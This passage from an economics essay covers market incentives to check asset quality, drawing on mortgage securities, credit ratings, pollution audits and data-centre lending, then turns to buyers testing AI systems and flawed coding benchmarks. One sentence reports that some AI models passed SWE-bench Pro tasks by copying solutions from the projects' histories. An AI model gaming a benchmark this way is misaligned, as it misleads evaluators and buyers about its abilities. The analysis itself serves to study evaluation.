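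Zou proves the general result that if a test becomes cheaper or more accurate without becoming perfect, the market needs a higher average quality to trade without testing and to escape the trap. With the better test, buyers would forgo testing only if the whole market had at least 15 good assets per bad one. Once they were testing, optimism could end the testing only if there were more than 52 good assets per bad one.

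These figures leave out the main argument for disclosure, that issuers might make fewer bad assets if buyers could recognise them. Zou says that a full assessment would need to include this effect. In the example, the better test would have to raise the average from ten good assets per bad one to fifteen to avoid harming liquidity. The model cannot be used to determine whether disclosure has an effect that large, because that depends on how issuers behave.

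In Stenzel and Wagner's model, disclosure does no harm once it leaves nothing more to discover. Zou's reasoning suggests that disclosure that complete is hard to achieve for complicated securities, since two competent analysts can read the same data and disagree.

On asset purchases, the model favours acting early. In the first three months or so after testing starts, a government could restore confidence by promising a minimum price for every asset. If buyers believed the promise, they would stop testing at once, and the government would not have to buy anything. Once the mix has fallen below 8.67, a return of confidence is not enough and the government has to remove some of the bad assets. The number it must buy grows with the delay:

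| Time since testing started | Bad assets on sale | Bad assets to remove before optimism can work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 106 | 0 |
| 1 year | 143 | 32 |
| 5 years | 228 | 113 |
| Much later | 250 | 135 |

Even then, the purchases only make recovery possible. If the government removed 135 bad assets and buyers remained pessimistic, they would keep testing. Removing 152 would prevent this by bringing the mix above 10.14, where a buyer would not test even if she expected everyone else to. Buying slightly too many assets would therefore be safer than buying slightly too few.

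The government could identify the bad assets without testing any. If it offered between 73 and 80 per asset, owners of good assets would refuse and owners of bad ones would accept, even if they expected the market to recover. Buying 135 assets this way would cost about 9,900. It would also reward holders of bad assets, which might encourage others to create more of them in a market with new issues.

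Zou contrasts the case for speed with a 2016 paper by Jonathan Chiu and Thorsten Koeppl. They find that trade can recover as soon as a government announces that it will buy bad assets later, so the government may save money by delaying the purchase. In Zou's model, an announcement has no such effect once the market has settled in the trap, at least if the promised price lies between a bad asset's value to its seller with testing and its value without testing (about 60 to 73 in the example).

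## Evidence from mortgage securities, paid auditors and data-centre debt

Zou developed the idea of an information trap to explain the history of US mortgage securities that private firms issue without a government guarantee. Investors checked these securities very little before 2007 and a good deal afterwards, and each of the four views can explain part of that history.

### Mortgage securities before and after the crisis

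A mortgage-backed security pays its holders from the repayments on a pool of home loans. Issuers usually split the pool into layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after those below it have lost everything. Rating agencies, which grade debt by its risk of default, gave most of the top tranches AAA, their best grade.

Investors seem to have done little checking of their own. Zou quotes *The Economist*, which wrote in 2014 that investors before 2008 had "piled in with no due diligence to speak of". This is a journalist's summary, not a measurement. Some deals also left little to check. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a company that buys bonds or loans, often including mortgage securities, and pays for them by issuing its own debt in tranches. Griffin and Tang report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*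 (2009) that rating agencies often analysed a CDO before it had bought all its assets, so their analysts worked from projections. Investors could not examine assets that the CDO had yet to choose.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked payments on privately issued mortgage securities through the end of 2013. Those rated AAA had lost only 2.3 percent on average, even though US house prices fell by about a quarter. Lower-rated securities did much worse.

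An investor with 10 million dollars in AAA securities would therefore have saved about 230,000 dollars if she had known exactly which ones would lose money. If she had put the chance of such a crash at one in ten, that knowledge would have been worth about 23,000 dollars to her, and she would have learned less from a real analysis. The 23,000 dollars might have paid for some reading, but not for a model of several thousand home loans. Dang and colleagues' explanation looks right for the top tranches, because few investors had much to gain from checking.

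The calculation leaves out two large sources of loss. Investors who had to sell in 2008 often got far less than the securities eventually paid. Investors also lost heavily on CDOs backed by the lower tranches of mortgage pools, even when they held the CDOs' AAA-rated debt.

Zou reports that after the crisis many investors stopped relying on ratings alone and built their own models. He cites a 2016 study by Wulf Kaal, which found that private funds had hired more analysts for this work. In January 2019, Zou described the market as still essentially dormant. Issuers have since sold more new securities, but far fewer than in 2005 and 2006.

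An information trap would explain the fall in new private issues, but so would cheaper competition from government-backed agencies. After 2008, these agencies guaranteed most new US mortgages, which left private issuers with fewer loans to package. New rules also made private issues more expensive. The information-trap theory is about the resale of existing securities, so the fall in new issues is only indirect evidence for it.

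### How liquidity changes as debt gets riskier

If Dang and colleagues are right, debt should be easy to trade while default is unlikely and harder to trade as default becomes more likely. Benmelech and Bergman (2018), in *Debt, Information, and Illiquidity*, tested this on the bonds of non-financial US companies, using trades from July 2002 to December 2012.

One of their measures of illiquidity uses the way prices bounce. If dealers buy a bond at 99 and sell it at 101, the recorded price jumps between the two even when there is no news, so rises tend to be followed by falls. The measure is

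illiquidity = −Cov(Δ*p*ₜ, Δ*p*ₜ₋₁),

where Δ*p*ₜ is the latest change in the logarithm of the price and Δ*p*ₜ₋₁ is the one before. The more strongly each change reverses the last, the higher the measure. Its average in the sample is 1.53. If bouncing were the only cause, that would mean a gap of about 2.5 percent between buying and selling prices.

Benmelech and Bergman sorted the bonds into ten groups by price and looked at how each bond's illiquidity changed as it moved between groups. The illiquidity measure fell by 1.29 when a bond moved from the cheapest tenth to the next cheapest, but changed by only 0.08 when a bond moved from the second most expensive tenth to the most expensive. Illiquidity therefore varies a great deal with price for bonds close to default and hardly at all for safe ones, as the theory predicts.

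Illiquidity could also cause low prices, since investors pay less for a bond that is hard to sell. To address this, Benmelech and Bergman used only the changes in bond prices that they could predict from the share prices of the issuer and its industry. For oil and gas companies, they also used the oil price. Bonds that lost value for these reasons became less liquid too. This is good evidence if share prices are linked to bond trading only through bond prices. That assumption is doubtful for 2008, when many dealers were losing money across their holdings.

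Leaving out the crisis years weakens the effect but does not remove it. In 2008 and 2009, a 10-dollar fall in the price of a bond with a face value of 100 dollars raised the illiquidity measure by about 1.7. In the other years, the same fall raised the measure by about 0.8, which is still half the average. Dealers' financial trouble probably explains some of the difference.

Among bonds with the same current rating, those that were first rated higher are less liquid. For example, a bond that has fallen from AA to BB is harder to trade than one that has been BB since it was issued. Benmelech and Bergman connect this to a 2013 model by Samuel Hanson and Adi Sunderam, in which investors in very safe debt never build the means to analyse it, so few people know how to value it when it becomes risky. Dang and colleagues' model leaves out this effect, because checking costs the same there however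 long investors have gone without it.

Companies that more stock analysts follow also have more liquid bonds, and their bonds lose less liquidity when prices fall. Analysts share their findings with many investors at once, which may reduce the advantage of the few who know most. (Large, well-known companies attract both analysts and bond traders, so the analysts may not deserve all the credit.)

None of this shows that investors acquired information. Benmelech and Bergman use the cost of trading to infer what investors know, and the same pattern would appear if some sellers had known more from the start, as in Akerlof's market. In a separate study of the crises of 1873 and 2008–09, they examined a rival explanation, that markets become illiquid when investors disagree. They found that adverse selection explained much of the rise in illiquidity and that differences of opinion explained little.

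Lenders' own records come closer to showing what lenders know. In *Bad times, good credit*, Becker, Bos and Roszbach (2015) found that a large Swedish bank's internal ratings separated good borrowers from bad ones best in recessions and worst in good times. The bank may have examined borrowers more closely when defaults were more likely. But weak companies are also easier to spot in a recession, so the bank may have learned more without extra effort.

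### When everyone expects a bank to do badly

Iorgova and Ross (2021), in *Investor Information and Bank Instability during the European Debt Crisis*, point out that investors have little reason to research banks' short-term debt outside crises. Brancati and Macchiavelli (2019), in *The information sensitivity of debt in good and bad times*, studied bank debt in a crisis, when investors had reason to research it, and found that more precise information made weak banks look more likely to default.

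The effect sizes come from an earlier version of the work, in Macchiavelli (2015), *Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*. It measures default risk by the yearly premium for insuring a bank's debt, and the precision of information by how closely professional forecasters agree about the bank's profits. Between September 2007 and December 2012, when forecasts for a bank were poor, a one-standard-deviation increase in agreement raised the premium by 1.04 to 2.01 percentage points, or 104,000 to 201,000 dollars a year on 10 million dollars of debt.

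Brancati and Macchiavelli favour the explanation that agreement can raise the premium because lenders worry about one another as well as about the bank's profits. Suppose a bank will fail if half its lenders refuse to renew their loans. If opinions vary widely, a pessimistic lender can hope that enough of the others are optimists. But if everybody has seen the same gloomy forecast, each lender expects the rest to leave and has a reason to leave first. Without this worry, agreement should ordinarily lower the premium, because uncertainty about a bank's profits usually hurts lenders, who gain nothing if the bank does better than it needs to and lose if it does much worse.

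Agreement among forecasters also made the premium react more to their forecasts. In the 2015 version, a change in expected profits moved the premium about 2.5 times as much when forecasters agreed closely as when they did not. Brancati and Macchiavelli (2015), in *The Role of Dispersed Information in Pricing Default*, conclude that this effect mattered more than the usual measures of a bank's fragility, and that greater transparency can make weaker banks more likely to default.

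That conclusion assumes that agreement is a sign of precise information. Forecasters may also agree because they all have old information, as in the model by Shrestha and colleagues, or because they copy one another. In most of the 2015 estimates, agreement had no clear effect before the crisis, from January 2005 to August 2007. The estimates for that period are unreliable because the statistical method needs outside factors that predict the forecasts well, and the factors used were poor predictors in those years.

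Prices also suggest that debt investors became better informed. Foley-Fisher, Gorton and Verani (2024) looked at how well the debt and share prices of large companies outside banking predicted the future state of the banks. During the 2007–2009 crisis, debt prices became about 50 percent more informative than share prices. One reason was that investors feared banks would be unable to refinance the companies' debt, so its holders needed to know how the banks were doing.

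### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit ratings are one way to avoid free-riding. Agencies once sold their ratings to investors by subscription, but in the early 1970s they began charging issuers instead. Economists often link the change to the photocopier, which made it easy for investors to share a report one of them had bought. When the issuer pays, copying doesn't reduce the agency's revenue. But the agency then depends on the issuer for its income and, as in Long's model of car inspections, may earn more by being less accurate.

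Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main rating agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its model would have rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84 percent of the cases where the two differed, and 12.1 percentage points larger on average.

The agency made its largest upward adjustments to the CDOs that its model rated worst:

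| CDOs, grouped by the model's AAA share | AAA share in the model | AAA share in the actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% |

The weakest and strongest groups differed by about 43 points under the agency's own model but by 16 after the adjustments, so an investor who compared only the size of the AAA tranches would have missed most of the difference. In a $1 billion CDO from the weakest group, the adjustments turned about $268 million of lower-rated debt into AAA debt.

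An adjustment may have reflected something that the agency knew but its model left out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or an insurance policy on the debt, rather than a favour to the issuer. Griffin and Tang tested several such explanations and found that they did not account for the adjustments. If the agency had been using good private information, the CDOs that it adjusted upwards should have held up at least as well as the others. Instead, larger adjustments were followed by worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang (2012) kept this result in the published article.

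The 2009 draft also found that before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. This alone added just 2.7 points to the average AAA share. If the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, several grades lower, and investors would have paid about 20 percent less for them, or some $86 billion less across all 916 CDOs.

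The cause of the bias is harder to establish. Banks that arranged CDOs could run the agencies' software themselves, so they usually knew the likely rating before asking for it. If they disliked an agency's terms, they could pay a small fee and switch to another. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails, and the president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that the commission had found no evidence that his agency had lowered its standards to please issuers.

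Economists call it rating shopping when an issuer gets a generous rating by picking the most optimistic of several honest agencies, and catering when agencies relax their judgement to win the issuer's business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid more for tranches with two ratings. If shopping were the whole problem, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, because their issuers may have avoided a stricter second agency. Agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

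All these comparisons are between agencies that issuers paid. They show that ratings were generous and suggest that competition made them worse, but they don't show how an agency paid by investors would have rated the same CDOs. That kind of comparison has to come from outside finance.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law there required many industrial plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

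Independent technicians measured the same emissions again to check how honest the auditors' reports were. The auditors reported that 7 percent of the plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while the technicians' measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many auditors had reported figures just under the limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules. Those plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

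Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, so here information did change a real decision. The plants' neighbours, who had no part in paying for the audits, probably benefited most.

The new rules almost certainly caused the improvement, because the plants subject to them were chosen at random. But the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because those plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements at the same time, with bonuses added later. A fixed fee from a central pool removes an auditor's reason to please the plant, but it gives her no reason to do the work, since she can write down a number without leaving her office.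 The repeat measurements may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as central payment.

Repeat measurements also need something that a second person can measure. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but nobody could measure a CDO's chance of default in 2006 in this way, and even a later default would not have proved that the original rating was careless. The lesson for credit ratings, or for AI evaluators whom developers pay, is therefore limited. Central payment might remove one source of bias in such cases, but checking the evaluator's work would be harder than it is for emissions.

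### Lending against data centres and chips

Companies that build data centres for AI now borrow heavily against the buildings, the chips and the rent tenants have promised. Lenders can read the leases and judge the tenants' credit, but they know much less about how long the chips will stay useful and whether anyone will want the building when the lease ends.

The largest buyers of chips disagree about how long chips last. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years in its report for the same year. Suppose a borrower buys chips for 100 million dollars and still owes the lender 40 million three years later. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, they are worth 50 million at that point, enough to cover the debt. If they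 last only four years, they are worth 25 million, which is 15 million less than the debt.

Many lenders therefore rely on the tenant. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has borrowed against its chips and its customers' contracts. According to its 2025 share prospectus, Microsoft provided 62 percent of the company's revenue in 2024. A lender to such a company depends largely on one or two customers continuing to pay.

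In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana that illustrates how a guarantee can replace checking. The debt paid for buildings, power and cooling. Meta first leased the site for only four years, but it also promised a capped payment if it left within the first 16 years and the site had lost too much value. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, a few grades below AAA, and Bloomberg reported that the bonds soon traded well above their face value. Investors who trusted Meta had little reason to study the site. Private loans against chips usually have no comparable public market, so outsiders cannot learn much from their prices.

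In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed 5 trillion dollars over five years, with about half coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. It warned that if AI share prices fell sharply, losses on this lending could increase risks to the financial system.

It is too early to say which of the four views fits. If tenants renew their leases, the lenders will have been right not to spend much on studying chips. If a large tenant leaves, many lenders will need the resale value of similar chips at the same time, and few will have any practice in estimating it.

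### What the record leaves undecided

Investors checked little before 2007, perhaps because they left the work to one another and to the rating agencies (the first view), or because the safest securities were not worth checking (the third view). The small losses on AAA mortgage securities support the third view. The CDO ratings support the first, since a buyer who looked past the rating could have avoided overpaying by about a fifth.

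Some evidence also supports the view that markets check too much. *The Greatest Trade Ever* (Zuckerman 2009) describes how John Paulson's hedge fund researched home loans and made about 15 billion dollars in 2007 by betting against securities backed by them. Whoever took the other side of those bets lost what the fund gained. The research could have had social value if it had discouraged bad lending, but most of the loans already existed.

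The bond data fit the third view best, but they do not rule out the fourth. Trading costs rise as debt gets riskier, which would happen if bad news gave investors a reason to check, or if investors started checking because they expected others to. Brancati and Macchiavelli's results suggest that lenders care what other lenders think, although the results concern whether a bank can renew its loans, not whether a buyer can resell a bond.

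A good test of Zou's trap would be whether the better securities sold faster than the worse ones once trade had slowed. Data on prices and new issues alone are not enough, because both would fall whether buyers were testing securities or simply offering less for them.

The plants in Gujarat had all the audits that the law required, yet the reports missed most of the violations. None of the four views deals with this problem directly. They are mostly about how much checking people will pay for, and they assume that buyers know how accurate a check is.

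## Whether buyers of AI systems test too little

Like the regulator in Gujarat, companies and public bodies that buy AI systems can easily get test results but have difficulty knowing how far to trust them. Most of the models above concern assets that people own and can resell, so some of their conclusions do not carry over to AI.

### Where the comparison with securities fails

A buyer of an AI system usually pays for access, by the month or by usage, and cannot resell it. Nobody accepts a software licence as payment, so the argument for leaving money-like debt unchecked does not apply. Zou's information trap does not apply either, because it arises only when buyers worry about the next buyer. A company also cannot learn from the price what better-informed customers know, because the developer sets the price and one customer's discovery that the system is bad at tax law does not change it.

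The argument that markets check too much is also much weaker for AI systems, because any number of companies can use the same good system, whereas an informed dealer who buys a good business leaves a worse mix for everyone else. The remaining waste is duplicated testing. In the earlier software example, a test costing 1 million dollars would have saved each of 200 companies only 100,000 dollars, so nobody ran it. If the test cost 50,000 dollars and companies kept their results to themselves, all 200 would run it, spending 10 million dollars to learn the same fact. The same market can therefore repeat cheap tests far too often and never run expensive ones that would save companies more in total than they cost.

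The free-rider problem also applies to buyers of AI systems, but it is weaker because a system's quality depends partly on the buyer's task. A system that summarises court judgments well may do badly on insurance claims. Suppose the other 199 companies share only a quarter of the risk that one company's test uncovers. Each of them then saves 25,000 dollars from the result instead of 100,000. The total saving falls from 20 million to about 5 million dollars, which is still five times what the test costs.

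Developers also replace or alter their systems every few months, and sometimes within weeks. Suppose a test costs 30,000 dollars and saves the buyer 10,000 for each month that the tested version stays in use. The test is worth buying only if the version lasts more than three months. Rapid change also makes it less attractive to wait for someone else's results, because they may describe a version that no longer exists. It favours buyers who can reuse a test. If rerunning the test on each new version costs 2,000 dollars, the initial 30,000 may be worth spending even when each version is short-lived.

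Buyers cannot resell a bad AI system, but they can pass on some of its harm to others. When a bank's AI wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the bank bears only part of the harm. The case that buyers test too little therefore rests on the risks they share with one another and on harm to people outside the sale. It is stronger if buyers also misjudge what they need to know.

### What people do with information about AI systems

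Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin looked cancerous. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Participants who delegated had to accept the system's answer, so they could not benefit from a bad system by choosing the opposite.

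Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and nobody told the participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which exposed two thirds of the bad systems but did not distinguish the rest from the good ones. Combining these two versions with the three numbers of bad systems gave six conditions. In a seventh, with nine bad systems, participants also saw a score for each system's training data quality, which was enough to identify the one good system.

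Erlei and colleagues designed the experiment on the assumption that people get about 55 percent of such decisions right alone. From their figures, one can work out how much the information should have helped somebody who used it perfectly, and compare that with what happened:

| Bad systems out of ten | Information shown | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, with perfect use | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, in the experiment |
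|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 0 | 0.3 (may be chance) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The scores have zero value for the same reason that the test in the first section is worthless. With nine bad systems, three of the four that show a high accuracy score are bad, so picking one of the four gives the right answer only 34 percent of the time. Participants should therefore answer everything themselves whether or not they see the scores.

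The calculation describes participants' behavior somewhat less well than the close match suggests. Without full information, they should have delegated every decision when three systems were bad and none when nine were. They delegated about 60 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. Seeing the accuracy scores had no clear effect on how often they delegated, but it helped because they chose better systems when they delegated.

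Even participants who could identify the good system delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions to AI. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of the scores. If so, better information about quality would not be enough to get people to use good systems. But only 30 participants were in this condition, and all of them saw a list in which nine out of ten systems were bad, which may have put some of them off AI.

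Participants got the information for free, so the experiment cannot show how much testing people would pay for, but it gives a reason to doubt that they would pay the right amount. Participants without any scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and thirty rounds of feedback barely corrected them. The value of a test depends on how common bad systems are, so buyers with beliefs like these would often misjudge it.

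### When automation gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that too little checking will become a bigger problem as AI improves. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Their model is mainly about checking the work an AI system produces, which continues long after the purchase. It ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives each task *i* two costs:

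cost of automating = *i* ÷ *K*

cost of checking = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

*K* is computing power, *w* is the wage of the person who checks the work, *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and *S* is the checkers' experience. A company automates a task if the cost of automating it is below *w*, and can afford to check the result if the cost of checking is below a budget *B*.

As an example with invented numbers, let *w* and *S* both be 1 and let *B* be 0.5. Suppose that *t* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among tasks of every difficulty, so people can afford to check half of them:

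| Computing power | Experience | Tasks automated | Tasks automated that nobody can afford to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 or more | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 or more | 0.8 | 100% | 60% |

The last row shows what happens if experience falls by a fifth. Catalini and colleagues expect it to fall because junior staff learn by doing routine work, and AI takes over that work first. In the long run, *S* equals the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades.

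The main results can be proved from the two cost formulas. The share of tasks worth automating approaches 100 percent as computing power grows. Losing routine work reduces people's experience, which can only lower the share of tasks they can afford to check. A larger budget, more practice or faster feedback can raise that share again. Making companies liable for the harm their AI systems do is one way to enlarge the budget, since they then have more to lose by not checking.

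Catalini and colleagues assume their formulas, and they take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given rather than estimating them from data. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that their paper cites research in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16 percent. This decline fits the story about junior staff, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

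The most important assumption is that more computing power makes automation cheaper but does not change the cost of checking. If it also halved the cost of checking, people in the example could afford to check every task, and the gap would disappear. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can check each other. Catalini and colleagues think such checks give false confidence, because similar systems share blind spots. Suppose one system makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of tasks. If a second system misses one in ten of those mistakes, 0.5 percent of tasks contain an uncaught mistake. If it misses half of them because it reasons like the first, the figure rises to 2.5 percent. In their model, the penalty for shared blind spots is large by assumption.

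Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to do. The model's results are more worrying for work whose faults take years to appear, such as corporate strategy.

The model also does not yet show that companies check too little. A company may leave work unchecked because checking it would cost more than it is worth. Catalini and colleagues argue that competitive markets underprice checking, since companies keep the gains from unchecked work while others bear part of the risk. They sketch this claim as one of a set of extensions and leave the full formal treatment to a later version of the paper.

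### When everyone relies on the same test

Catalini and colleagues cite SWE-bench to show how fast AI is improving. SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and its tasks are problems taken from real software projects. The best score rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in a year. Two audits in 2026 suggest that public benchmarks solve the free-riding problem less well than buyers may have thought, even though the results are free to buyers.

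In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks, and developers widely used it to report progress. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that AI systems had been trained on some of the problems. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that auditors examined 138 tasks that systems often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

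OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI built. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says it switched because the new benchmark provides a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. By then, the pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If that estimate is right for the public tasks, a system that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would have scored about 70 percent, so a system that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these may have been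 too easy to pass. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

Such errors are harder to notice when buyers all rely on one test. Suppose a test ranks the worse of two systems first 20 percent of the time. If 100 companies rely on the same test, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them choose the worse system. If each company runs its own, equally unreliable test, about 20 of them choose it. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when companies test separately, anybody who compares their results can see that about 80 favor one system, which is probably the better one.

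Public benchmarks also become less informative with use, which the free-riding models do not account for. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a reason to train their systems to do well on it, and discussions of its problems end up in training data, even unintentionally. A company's private test stays informative for longer because nobody else has seen it, but other companies then have to pay for their own.

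The episode also gives some support to those who trust the market, because a developer and a commercial evaluator found the faults in SWE-bench Pro and acted on them without any government telling them to. OpenAI had reasons to look, since it uses benchmarks in its own decisions about safety and deployment. Buyers who chose a system before the faults were found had faulty scores to work with.

### Cheap trials and easy switching

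A buyer can usually try an AI system on her own work before committing to it, instead of relying on a benchmark. For example, a company could give a system 200 old customer questions and pay staff 60 dollars an hour to spend ten minutes judging each answer. If the system is right about 90 percent of the time, the company would learn its accuracy to within about four percentage points for 2,000 dollars. House buyers often spend at least as large a share of the price on finding out less about what they are buying.

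A company that can easily switch systems may not need to test one before buying. Suppose a system is equally likely to earn the company 20,000 dollars a month or lose it 10,000. If the company must sign for a year, finding out beforehand would save it 60,000 dollars on average. If it can cancel after a month, and a bad system shows itself by then, finding out beforehand would save only 5,000 on average. A company that can cancel is therefore sensible to skip a 10,000-dollar test, because it can learn the same thing from a month of use at a lower expected cost.

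Many companies also use several systems at once, which makes comparison easy. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. But some said switching was becoming harder as they built longer automated processes around a particular model. The survey doesn't show how carefully they had tested the models.

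A trial of 200 questions is enough to find common mistakes. But if one answer in 10,000 causes serious harm, the trial has only a 2 percent chance of including such an answer. For a 95 percent chance of seeing one, the company would need about 30,000 questions, which would cost 300,000 dollars to judge at the same rate. A month of ordinary use may not reveal the problem either. An AI system is therefore an experience good, like wine, for common mistakes but closer to a credence good, like car repair, for rare failures.

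Cheap trials are a good reason to doubt that buyers test too little when mistakes are frequent and harm the buyer herself. This argument is weak for rare and serious failures, because they are the most expensive to find, many buyers of the same system share them, and much of the harm can fall on people who never bought it.

### Whether good sellers will reveal themselves

Sellers could also make testing unnecessary by publishing the truth. Suppose three AI systems are worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer who cannot tell them apart, so she will pay 60 for any of them. The seller of the best one gains by proving its quality and charging 90. The other two are worth 45 on average, so the seller of the middle one now gains by proving it is worth 60. The buyer can then infer that the seller who stays silent has the worst system. Economists call this unravelling, and the same process led car owners in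 Long's model to take free certificates.

Unravelling requires that disclosure costs little, that buyers can verify the claims, and that they treat silence as a bad sign. Forms that AI vendors fill in for American local governments show that these conditions are far from met in practice. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors 23 open questions about their products. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026).

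Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, although the form asks for them. Eighteen of those 21 named or alluded to a measure of performance without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested their systems on public data. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the questions were. Twenty-two forms got the lowest possible score on training data. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 forms got the highest score.

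More than half of the vendors stayed silent about performance. If unravelling had worked, only the worst would have done so, and it seems unlikely that so many were the worst. The interviews suggest several reasons. The Coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, so some vendors treat them as advertising. Vendors also worry about lawsuits and about what competitors might learn. The Coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete, not accurate, and some officials said they didn't want technical detail. A vendor that leaves out its error rate may therefore lose nothing.

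These vendors are not a random sample, and most of those interviewed came from small companies, not from developers of frontier AI systems. Officials can also ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague, and Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are most useful for starting these conversations. The study shows what vendors volunteer in public, but officials may learn more before they buy. There seems to be little comparable evidence about private companies.

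True results can also mislead. Suppose a system is exactly as good as its main rival, and its developer compares the two on ten benchmarks. The system will win about five of the comparisons by luck, and the developer can publish only those five. A sceptical buyer would mark the system down for the missing results, but only if she knew that the developer had run ten comparisons. Unravelling depends on buyers noticing that results are missing, which they can't do if they see only the published five.

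Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, identify a further obstacle, which is that a seller can gain by secretly changing which goods pass her test. In their example, 30 of a dealer's 100 cars are good and 70 are bad, and a customer will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer promises to pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, and to fail the rest. Customers would then buy any car that passes, since half of those are good. But they see only how many cars pass, not how the dealer decides. She earns 2 for each car she sells, and an unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If she keeps her promise, she gets 60 × 2 = 120. If she secretly fails the 30 good cars and passes 60 bad ones, she sells just as many cars and gets 120 + 30 = 150.

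Customers ignore a seller's ratings if they cannot check how she applies her published rating policy, even if she means well. Lin and Liu prove that in a market for lemons, a seller cannot credibly disclose any useful information through such ratings. If she could bind herself to a policy, she would reveal everything, which would remove the inefficiency Akerlof described.

This result may not hold for AI, because developers license software instead of handing it over. The dealer cheats to keep the good cars, but a developer keeps nothing extra when a customer turns down a licence. If each licence earns 2 whether the system is good or bad, the developer gets 120 whether or not it rates its systems honestly. Lin and Liu show that every disclosure policy is credible when the seller's payoff does not depend on quality.

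This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small difference in profit could sway a developer that is otherwise indifferent between lying and honesty. If customers of good systems renew more often, the developer prefers to sell good ones and honest ratings are credible. If good systems use more computing power for each answer, it may prefer to sell bad ones at the same price, which puts it back in the dealer's position. The model also assumes that customers can observe the overall pattern of ratings, but a developer with only three systems on sale has too few ratings to show much of a pattern.

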